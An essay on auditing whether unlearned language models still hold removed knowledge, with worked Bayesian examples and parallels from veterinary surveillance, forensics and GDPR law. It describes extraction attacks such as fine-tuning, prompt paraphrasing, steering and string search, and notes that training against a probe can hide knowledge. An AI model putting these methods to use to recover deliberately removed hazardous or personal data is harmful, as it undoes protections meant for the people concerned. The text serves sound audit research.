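Training a model against a probe can also create a new way of hiding knowledge. Song and colleagues added a penalty on the J-Access score to an unlearning method. With the strongest penalty, the score dropped from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of held-out answers that fine-tuning brought back rose from 28% to 39%. That share was much lower in low-scoring models that had not been trained against the probe, such as 2.5% in a group unlearned with GradDiff that scored 0.09. The same low score is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent if the developer has used the probe in training.

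### Choosing the next attack

The best next attack is one that would probably succeed against the ways of hiding knowledge that are still plausible after the earlier attacks. In the example, that is the unknown way, so the auditor can't design an attack specifically for it, but can look for one that works on a different principle from the earlier ones. Suppose such an attack has d = 0.3 against output suppression, 0.3 against scrambled representations and 0.5 against the unknown way. The table compares it with another round of each earlier attack, assuming that a new round is independent of the old one within each way of hiding.

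| Next attack | Average d at the start | d after the three failures | Likelihood ratio of another failure | Posterior after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 49% |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.18 | 1.2 | 54% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.29 | 1.4 | 57% |
| New attack | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 63% |

The new attack would have been the weakest of the four choices at the start, but after three failures it is the strongest. It also has a 23% chance of finding the knowledge, compared with 15% for another round of fine-tuning. However, d = 0.5 against an unknown way is a guess, and the advantage over more fine-tuning would disappear if d were about 0.3.

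Che and colleagues' data support choosing a mixture of attacks. They tested which sets of three attacks best predicted how well the most successful prompt attack would do against models from a held-out unlearning method. Each of the five best sets included at least one prompt attack and at least one tampering attack. With sets of four, allowing tampering attacks improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain is modest, but the prompt attacks being predicted closely resembled those available as predictors. A new kind of attack would probably be harder to predict from prompt attacks alone.

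An auditor with access to the weights should run fine-tuning attacks early. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of them, it also matched or beat an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. If fine-tuning fails, prompt attacks that fail afterwards will probably add little evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

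### How vets establish freedom from disease

Countries that export livestock have to show that their herds are free of certain infections, usually from a long series of negative tests. The method starts from a design prevalence, which is the smallest share of infected animals that the survey is meant to detect. If p is the design prevalence and Se is the chance that the test detects an infected animal, a random sample of n animals from a large population contains at least one positive with probability

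1 − (1 − p × Se)ⁿ.

This is the survey's sensitivity, and it corresponds to d. It is 91% for a sample of 300 animals if the design prevalence is 1% and the test detects 80% of infected animals. Vets then use Bayes' rule to turn a negative survey into a probability of freedom from infection.

Stresman, Cameron and Drakeley (2017), in *Freedom from Infection*, apply the same calculation to malaria. If a clinic's reports have a sensitivity of 5%, three years of monthly reports without a case give 99% confidence that there are fewer than three infections in the area, and five years give the same confidence that there are fewer than two. They also show that targeting a population with five times the usual risk reduces the number of clusters of people a survey needs to reach 85% sensitivity from 421 to 199.

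In practice, surveillance combines several sources, such as farm visits, slaughterhouse inspections and blood tests. Since 2007, vets have commonly used scenario trees to combine them. A tree divides the animals into groups with different risks, then branches on whether an animal is infected and whether each step of the surveillance detects the infection. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that branch, and adding up the branches that end in detection gives the sensitivity. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, which introduced the method, allows for dependence between animals and between sources. Stresman and colleagues explain that combining sources means subtracting their overlap, and that branches with low probabilities of detection show where surveillance needs improvement.

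The audit example is a small scenario tree that branches first on how the knowledge is hidden and then on the results of the three attacks. In veterinary terms, the attacks have a combined sensitivity of 88%, meaning that if the model has the knowledge, there is an 88% chance that at least one attack extracts it. Sensitivity is lowest when the knowledge is hidden in an unknown way.

Trees become unwieldy when there are many sources, and many of their branches turn out to lead to the same result. A Bayesian network stores the same probabilities more compactly, as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In an audit, an arrow would run from the way of hiding to each attack. The auditor can then add other shared causes, such as a scoring program that all three attacks use. If there is a 5% chance that a bug in it marks every answer wrong, the chance that all three attacks fail on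 a model with the knowledge rises from 0.116 to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.116 = 0.161.

The ratio falls from 8.6 to 6.2, and the posterior from 49% to 41%.

*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (2024) sets out the assumptions behind these methods, several of which don't carry over to audits. Vets usually assume that false positives are impossible, because they investigate every positive animal until they confirm or rule out infection. An auditor can also investigate a successful extraction, but relearning may have taught the model the answer, and without a good reference model there may be no conclusive follow-up test.

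Vets can also draw a random sample from a list of farms or animals. An auditor can do this with facts, and a design prevalence is a sensible way to state how much remaining knowledge would matter. But there is no list of all possible attacks to sample from, and auditors mostly choose attacks that are already published. Unlearning may also hide every fact in the same way, so the results of testing 300 facts with one attack may be less independent than the results of testing 300 animals.

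An extraction attempt can miss knowledge that a model has, just as an antibody test misses cattle persistently infected with bovine viral diarrhoea, which shed large amounts of virus but produce no antibodies. Vets know about these animals and can use a different test, but an auditor has to allow for knowledge hidden in ways that nobody has described. A developer may also train a model to resist an attack, a problem with no equivalent in veterinary testing because nobody breeds viruses to evade the tests.

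The probability of freedom from infection declines between surveys because an infection can return from outside. A model, by contrast, can't regain lost knowledge unless its weights change, for example through further training. But new attacks can show that earlier failures were weaker evidence than they seemed.

When experts guess a test's sensitivity, a missed infection can't prove them wrong, because any sensitivity below 100% allows for some misses. An optimistic guess at d in an audit is just as hard to refute with later failures, which is a reason to measure d on known-positive models.

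### One success among many failures

If one attack succeeds and several fail, the failures seldom matter much. They don't matter at all if the successful attack has f = 0, just as one confirmed case of malaria shows that a region isn't free of the disease. If f is small but not zero, the failures still count, but the auditor has to calculate their weight from the same possible ways of hiding knowledge as before.

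Suppose that fine-tuning succeeds in the example while the paraphrased prompts and the probe fail, and that fine-tuning has an f of 0.001. The chance of this pattern is 0.169 if the model has the knowledge and 0.001 if it doesn't. The odds that the knowledge is absent therefore fall by a factor of 169, which lowers the probability of absence from 10% to 0.07%.

Now suppose that the developer objects and runs ten more rounds of paraphrased prompts, all of which fail. The probability of absence is then 0.14%. If the knowledge is hidden, it is now most likely hidden by scrambled representations, and paraphrased prompts rarely work against those, so the auditor should expect them to fail. Using the average d of 0.375 would wrongly bring the probability of absence back up to 6.7%, because each failure would multiply the odds by 1.6.

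This depends on the success being real. The gradient-guided search that raised accuracy from 27% to 62% in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* would be nearly conclusive if the same search did nothing for a reference model. But Feng and colleagues found that a prompt tuned on a few questions can raise accuracy on many others in one answer format and not in another. The auditor should repeat the successful attack on a reference model, with fresh questions and a second way of scoring. A second attack can also confirm the result, but only if its false recoveries have a different source. Two independent attacks with f = 0.1 would both be wrong 1% of the time, but this rises to 5% if they use the same lenient scoring program and c₀ is 0.04.

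### A score just over the threshold

A marginal success should count for less than an ordinary one. On the earlier test of 200 four-choice questions, models without the knowledge average 25% and models with it average 35%. If the threshold is 60 correct answers, a success divides the odds of absence by about 16. A score of 61 is a success, but that exact score is only 1.9 times as likely if the knowledge is present as if it is absent. If the prior probability of absence is 10%, the score lowers it to 5.6%, whereas counting it as an ordinary success would lower it to 0.7%.

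Running many attacks makes marginal successes more common. With f = 0.06 for each of eleven independent attacks, a model without the knowledge has a 49% chance of passing at least one threshold. An auditor who reports only the highest score will therefore find "recovered" knowledge in about half of such models.

The remedy is to repeat that attack on new questions and use the scores from both runs.

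### Traces that no attack can turn into answers

Sometimes a probe finds signs of the knowledge in a model even though no attack can extract an answer from it. How far these signs should outweigh the failed attacks depends on the probe's f and on whether those attacks could have worked.

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) give a model a question about Harry Potter and its answer, then the same text with the names replaced, so that Harry Potter becomes Alex Ryden. They subtract the model's internal state for the second text from its state for the first, which removes much of the wording's effect. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. Peleg and colleagues call this scattering activation fragmentation.

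They compared 96 question-and-answer pairs about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors, whom none of their ten models knew. Their main measures showed less scatter for Harry Potter in all ten. But for each measure they picked the layer with the largest separation, which makes the difference look larger. At a single layer, one of those measures showed more scatter for Harry Potter in two Qwen models. Scatter also varied so much between models that a threshold that works for one can fail completely for another. On a scale from 0 to 2, a Gemma model scored 0.89 on the invented authors, while a Qwen model scored 1.15 on Harry Potter.

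Peleg and colleagues then applied several unlearning methods to three models and attacked the unlearned models. After gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B no longer gave correct answers about Harry Potter, but its scatter was 0.53, compared with 0.59 before unlearning, so by this measure it had kept its knowledge of the subject. The trace weakened for the other two subjects, with scatter rising from 0.53 to 0.80 for Star Wars and from 0.42 to 0.75 for Shakespeare. Three attacks recovered nothing on any of the three subjects: steering the model's activations, putting five example questions and answers in the prompt, and searching for a string of text to add to the question.

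Those failures are weak evidence of absence, because none of the three attacks had a demonstrated d on the original model. The searched string scored zero on all three original models, which still had the knowledge, but 100% on many unlearned models, so something may have gone wrong in one set of runs. The example questions improved the original Llama-3 model's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and steering made its correct answers slightly less frequent. But steering worked on the same model after other unlearning methods, so its failure may provide some evidence of absence.

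The trace doesn't prove that the knowledge is present either. The text contained the answers, so the probe measured how the model reacted to them, not whether it could supply them. A model might also recognise Harry Potter in general without knowing the particular facts the developer wanted to remove. Peleg and colleagues had no reference model trained without Harry Potter, so the probe's f for this purpose is unknown.

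Peleg and colleagues also found that the link between scatter and recovery depends on the attack. Across 44 or 45 unlearned models, more scatter went with less recovery from example questions (a rank correlation of −0.51). But on related measures, it went with more recovery from steering (0.48) and from searched strings (0.45). They suggest that example questions need one coherent direction, while the other two attacks can exploit a more dispersed representation, but they haven't tested this. Until somebody does, an auditor shouldn't treat high scatter as a sign that every attack will fail.

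The invented example shows how much the probe's f matters. Suppose that paraphrased prompts and fine-tuning both fail, which raises the probability of absence from 10% to 41%, and that the probe then finds a trace. If f is 0, meaning the probe never finds a trace in a model without the knowledge, the knowledge is certainly present. If f is 0.01, the probability of absence falls to 2.5%. If f is 0.05, it falls only to 12%, slightly above the initial 10%.

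A trace is weaker evidence after the two attacks have failed. Their failure makes output suppression unlikely, which lowers d, the probe's chance of detecting knowledge that is still there, from its average of 0.635 to 0.27. With f = 0.05, a trace then divides the odds by 5.4 instead of 12.7.

The trace also helps the auditor decide what to try next. If the knowledge is present, there is now a 67% chance that the unlearning scrambled its representations and an 11% chance that it is hidden in an unknown way. Another round of fine-tuning, which has d = 0.8 against scrambled representations, is therefore a better choice than it was when all three attacks had failed.

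Probes may be less useful for deciding which facts remain. Song and colleagues found that J-Access scores significantly exceeded the reference model's in 73% of their 398 unlearned models, but the scores barely predicted which answers fine-tuning would bring back (AUROC 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). They suggest that unlearning mostly blocks a route that many facts share, so retraining on a few facts reopens it for others. An auditor can therefore treat a raised score as evidence about the model as a whole, but should give it almost no weight in judging whether the model still knows one person's address.

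## Reporting the result and deciding on it

The auditor rarely decides what happens to the model. An executive decides whether to release it, or a regulator decides whether the developer has met a legal duty. These people may disagree with one of the auditor's inputs and want to see what happens when they change it, so an audit report should contain:

- The two hypotheses, with the list of target facts and the reference model that defines absence.
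- Every attack, including those that succeeded, crashed or stopped early, with its settings, budget, number of runs and threshold.
- The d and f of each attack, the number and type of models behind each figure, and a clear label on any figure that is a guess.
- The assumed dependence between the attacks, for example as a list of ways of hiding with their probabilities.
- The combined likelihood ratio and how far it moves when the doubtful inputs change.
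- The posterior for several priors.

For the invented audit in which paraphrased prompts, fine-tuning and a probe all failed, the last two items would look like this.

| Assumed chance of an unknown way of hiding | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 5% prior | From a 10% prior | From a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 55% | 72% | 96% |
| 10% | 8.6 | 31% | 49% | 90% |
| 30% | 3.6 | 16% | 28% | 78% |

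An auditor who published only the 96% would be reporting the most favourable assumptions in the table.

### How forensic scientists report evidence

Forensic scientists and courts divide the work in a similar way. Under a 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), forensic scientists report a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the findings under two competing propositions, usually the prosecution's and the defence's. They leave the probability of the propositions themselves to the court, which has heard the other evidence.

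Confusing the two probabilities is a well-known error called transposing the conditional. In the invented audit, all three attacks would fail on 12% of models that have the knowledge. From a 10% prior, the chance that this model has it is 51%, though a careless reader might conclude that it is 12%.

ENFSI also recommends that scientists write down the possible findings, and how probable each is under either proposition, before examining anything. If a scientist already knows the result, a colleague who doesn't should make the assessment. An auditor can do the same by fixing d, f and the thresholds before running the attacks. If the planned attacks are unlikely to distinguish between the hypotheses, the auditor should tell the client before the client pays for them.

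The propositions should also stay the same once the results are in. In one of the guideline's examples, police suspect a man of kicking in a double-glazed window, and the examiner expects his clothes to carry many fragments from both panes. The examiner finds only two fragments, both matching the same pane. Reporting only how well those two match would be misleading, because the missing fragments count against the accusation ("No result is also a finding"). Likewise, an auditor testing whether a model has lost some facts should not switch afterwards to the easier claim that the model no longer states them.

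The ENFSI guideline offers a verbal scale, in which ratios from 2 to 10 give "weak" support, from 10 to 100 "moderate" support, and from 100 to 1,000 "moderately strong" support. The invented audit's ratio of 8.6 is therefore weak support for the absence of knowledge. ENFSI warns that readers can misread weak support for one proposition as support for the other, so the number should appear beside the word.

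Leaving the prior to the reader, as forensic experts do, works less well for unlearning. A court can form a prior from witnesses and alibis, but a regulator may know nothing about how well unlearning methods have worked in the past. If an auditor reports only the likelihood ratio, such a reader has to guess the prior, and many will guess even odds. The auditor should probably give the ratio first, then several priors with the grounds for each. The ratio also depends on judgment, because the auditor has to assume some chance that the knowledge is hidden in an unknown way.

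### Working back from a target

A decision-maker who wants a certain level of confidence can work out in advance what the audit must achieve. This table assumes a 10% prior and no false recoveries. The last two columns use the rule of succession and count a known-positive model as missed only if every attack fails on it.

| Target probability of absence | Required ratio | Highest acceptable miss rate | Known-positive models needed, with none missed | The same from a 50% prior |
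|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 11% | 7 | 0 |
| 80% | 36 | 2.8% | 34 | 2 |
| 95% | 171 | 0.58% | 169 | 17 |
| 99% | 891 | 0.11% | 889 | 97 |

A handful of known-positive models is too few to raise a 10% prior to a 95% posterior. If the attacks expose all five of five such models, the likelihood ratio is 7 and the posterior is 44%. Reaching 95% requires a miss rate of 0.58%, and 169 models without a miss support that rate only as an average over the values it might have. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that, the auditor would need 511 models without a miss. Dorna and colleagues built 30, and those did not conceal their knowledge.

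Although it costs much less, planting 169 facts in one model is no substitute for building 169 models, because one round of unlearning may hide all the facts in the same way. An auditor could build many small models instead, but would then have to argue that attacks miss knowledge no more often in large models than in small ones.

False recoveries slightly lower the highest acceptable miss rate. If the audit uses eleven independent attacks, each with f = 0.02, all eleven fail on only 80% of the models that lack the knowledge, and the limit falls from 0.58% to 0.47%.

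Unknown ways of hiding knowledge are a bigger obstacle. The auditor has to be 99.4% sure that, if the model still has the knowledge, it is not in a form that every attack would miss. Known-positive models help only with the forms they include.

The confidence target may be too low if absence is only one step in a longer argument. Developers sometimes justify releasing a model with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case arguing that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, and they calculated that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. If the absence of some knowledge were one of the components, a 10% prior probability of absence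 would call for a likelihood ratio of more than 1,200.

The calculation treats the seven components as independent. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the requirement might ease if several different arguments supported the same claim. They also point out that a developer can make a weaker claim with more confidence. For example, a developer might claim that an attacker with a stated budget would recover at most 5% of the facts, rather than that the knowledge is absent. An audit can test that weaker claim more directly, and it may be enough for the decision.

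### Choosing by expected cost

The right target depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let L be the loss from releasing a model that still has the knowledge, and W the loss from holding back a model that lacks it. Releasing has the lower expected loss when the odds that the knowledge is absent exceed L/W. A target of 95% therefore implies that a wrongful release is 19 times as harmful as a needless delay. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, the odds have to reach 1,000 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 9,000 if the prior is 10%. No realistic set of failed attacks will produce a ratio that high, so the developer would have to rely on other safeguards or keep the model back.

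Vets have moved towards this kind of reasoning. European rules on animal disease often prescribe the inputs: which animals to sample, how many, and with which test. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes three generations of standards that specify the result instead. The first sets a minimum sensitivity for the whole surveillance programme, the second a minimum probability that the country is free of infection, and the third weighs errors by their cost. When false positives are impossible,

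total cost = cost of surveillance + P(missed infection) × cost of missing it.

More surveillance raises the first term and lowers the second, and the best programme minimises the sum. Analysts have used this approach to compare two ways of inspecting pork for bovine tuberculosis in Denmark.

A rule that every developer must run ten named attacks would be an input standard. Developers could satisfy it with attacks that almost never work, or train their models against those ten. A minimum d for the whole set of attacks would be harder to satisfy with little effort and, unlike the later two generations, would not require agreement on a prior. But a developer with a poor unlearning method would face the same requirement as one with a good method.

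The cost formula also shows when to stop testing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model still has the knowledge. Releasing it in that state would cost $50 million, and catching the problem first would cost $10 million in repairs, so a successful attack saves $40 million. With f = 0, another attack is worth its price if

P(present) × d × $40 million > cost of the attack.

An attack with d = 0.5 is worth up to $2 million here. If it fails, the chance that the model has the knowledge falls to 5.3%, and a second, independent attack of the same strength is worth up to $1.05 million. If that fails too, a third is worth only $0.54 million. At $1 million per attack, the developer should therefore stop after two. If the attacks tend to miss the same models, even the second is probably not worth $1 million.

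These figures are invented, and nobody can reliably estimate how much harm the misuse of hazardous biology would cause. The decision may still be clear if it is the same across the whole range of plausible estimates.

### Taking the worst prior

An auditor who can defend only a few probabilities can use the least favourable prior that fits them. This method, called conservative Bayesian inference, is used in the work on judging software by earlier products, and it also applies directly to judging whether something is absent.

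The closest example comes from Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*. An assessor gives a probability θ that a program will never fail, and a probability x that its failure rate is above some value y. The worst prior puts all of x exactly at y, and puts the remaining probability, 1 − x − θ, on failure rates so close to zero that no test would reveal them. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the program is perfect is at least

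θ / [1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.5, x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, 100,000 tests without a failure raise this lower bound from 50% to only 52.6%. The assessor has not specified how the remaining 45% of the prior probability is spread below y, so the calculation has to allow for a program that is faulty but almost never fails.

In an audit, the equivalent of that program is a model whose knowledge the attack almost never finds. Suppose an auditor gives a 10% probability to absence and a 60% probability to the knowledge being present and each attempt having at least an even chance of finding it. The auditor has no view on d for the other 30%. After 20 failures that are independent for any given d, the probability of absence is at least

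0.1 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5²⁰) ≈ 25%.

More failed attempts won't further raise the probability that the model lacks the knowledge. A 30% probability that the knowledge is there and the attack can't detect it would set the same limit.

Zhao and colleagues consider their lower bound too pessimistic to be useful. They argue that a reasonable assessor wouldn't concentrate probability on one non-zero failure rate, so they try restricting the priors to smooth curves with a single peak. Within one family of such curves, the same 100,000 tests raise the probability of perfection from 50% to 97.8%. Auditors would find this restriction harder to justify because attacks can be blind, which makes some concentration of probability at d = 0 reasonable.

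Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, distinguish conservatism, which concerns whether the worst posterior is still acceptable, from robustness, which concerns the gap between the worst and the best. In the audit above, the best case is almost 100%, because the missing 30% might also consist of knowledge that 20 attempts would almost certainly have found. The posterior therefore ranges from 25% to nearly 100%, so the auditor's stated beliefs don't settle the question, and the auditor has to learn more about d to narrow the range.

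Salako and Muhammad also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. Knowledge that is almost impossible to find is the worst case for a claim that the knowledge is absent, but close to the best case for a claim that the same attack will keep failing. Auditors therefore need to know which claim the decision-maker cares about before they choose a worst case.

### An "insignificant" likelihood in European law

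European privacy law depends on the second kind of claim. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information. In 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The Board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that this depends on the model.

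The Board requires two likelihoods to be insignificant for every person concerned: that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone obtains such data from queries, whether on purpose or by accident. It doesn't give a number for "insignificant". Regulators should assess both likelihoods given all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, considering the cost, the time, the technology available and how it is developing.

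A posterior of absence answers only part of this. The likelihood of extraction is roughly

P(present) × P(someone extracts it, if present).

If an audit leaves a 5% chance that a person's data are present, and a 2% chance that anyone would extract them if they are, the likelihood of extraction is 0.1%. So a model could meet the test while still containing the data. But the 2% is not the audit's d, because thousands of people may attack a public model for years, using methods the auditor never tried. The EDPB accepts that a model open only to employees may need less testing than a public one, though regulators should also consider what someone with direct access to the model could do.

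The requirement applies to each person, so a low average risk is not enough. If the average probability of extraction across 1,000 people is 0.5%, the risk might be small for everyone, or five people's data might be certain to be extracted. An auditor should look separately at the people most likely to be exposed, such as those whose details appeared many times in the training data.

The EDPB also tells regulators that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. This is a sound warning about untested methods, but it is too strict if taken literally, since attacks that work in similar ways tend to succeed and fail on the same models. Regulators should ideally see who ran the tests, when, how and how extensively, along with the results and the threats the developer considered. If they cannot confirm from this that the measures worked, they may find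 that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. An attack with no measured d is therefore unlikely to help a developer much.

The EDPB's later *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July 2026, confirms that the likelihood doesn't have to be zero. It recommends reassessing the likelihood periodically, because methods improve and more outside information becomes available. An attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person. But an attack isn't effective if the attacker infers one employee's salary correctly and can't tell whose, because the attacker doesn't know which result to believe. Auditors therefore have a reason to measure false recoveries as well as real ones.

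The draft also contains a comparison very close to using a reference model. To check whether an inference about John Smith depends on his data, the analyst tries it on two versions of the anonymised data, one made with his records and one without. If the inference works equally well on both, it comes from information about the population. Applying this test to a model would mean retraining it without one person's records, which few developers will do for every person who complains.

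Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026. The law behind the guidelines may also change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that EU governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but still have to negotiate the wider reform.

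The test in both documents is whether anyone can identify people from a whole model or dataset. Unlearning one person's records doesn't make a model anonymous if it still holds other people's. The draft expressly doesn't cover laws that require a company to erase data, so a low likelihood of extraction doesn't by itself show that a developer has complied with an erasure request.

### The case against a single number

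In the invented audit, the posterior of 49% depends on a guess about unknown ways a model could hide knowledge and on a prior that a developer would dispute. Other defensible choices give anything from 16% to 96%. The 49% looks like a measurement, and a summary for executives may leave out the assumptions behind it.

Xu and colleagues prefer a profile of evidence to an aggregate score. The profile records tests, results and assumptions under six headings: how much of the target's influence remains, whether unrelated information has changed, whether the model is still useful, whether the removal withstands attacks, whether it lasts through later updates, and whether the tests covered every place where the information might survive. The last heading matters for products that combine a model with a search index or a memory, because the information could be gone from the weights but remain in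 a stored conversation. A posterior about the weights doesn't cover that possibility, and it can't show whether unlearning damaged the model's knowledge of chemistry while removing its knowledge of weapons.

These are good reasons not to publish the posterior alone, but a profile doesn't show how much each passed test should count. A translation attack with d = 0.03 and a fine-tuning attack with d = 0.8 would both appear as passes under the heading on attacks, although with f = 0 the failure of the first multiplies the odds of absence by 1.03 and the failure of the second by 5. A list of passes also doesn't show that five similar prompt attacks provide little more evidence than one. The profile should include the likelihood ratio and its inputs under the heading on attacks.

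Barrett and colleagues reach a similar view of safety cases. They found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but trying to do so exposed doubts and led to better arguments. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had several language models play a panel of experts. This also makes the reasoning easier to inspect, though a panel can give the same wrong answer every time. They recommend that people from outside the company look for flaws, and that developers prioritize doubts by how much they affect confidence, how likely they are to be justified and how much work they would take to resolve.

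In the invented audit, raising fine-tuning's d against scrambled representations from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the posterior from 49% to 52%, while reducing the chance of an unknown way of hiding from 10% to 1% would raise it to 72%. The next month of work should therefore go into looking for new ways a model can hide knowledge rather than into strengthening fine-tuning.
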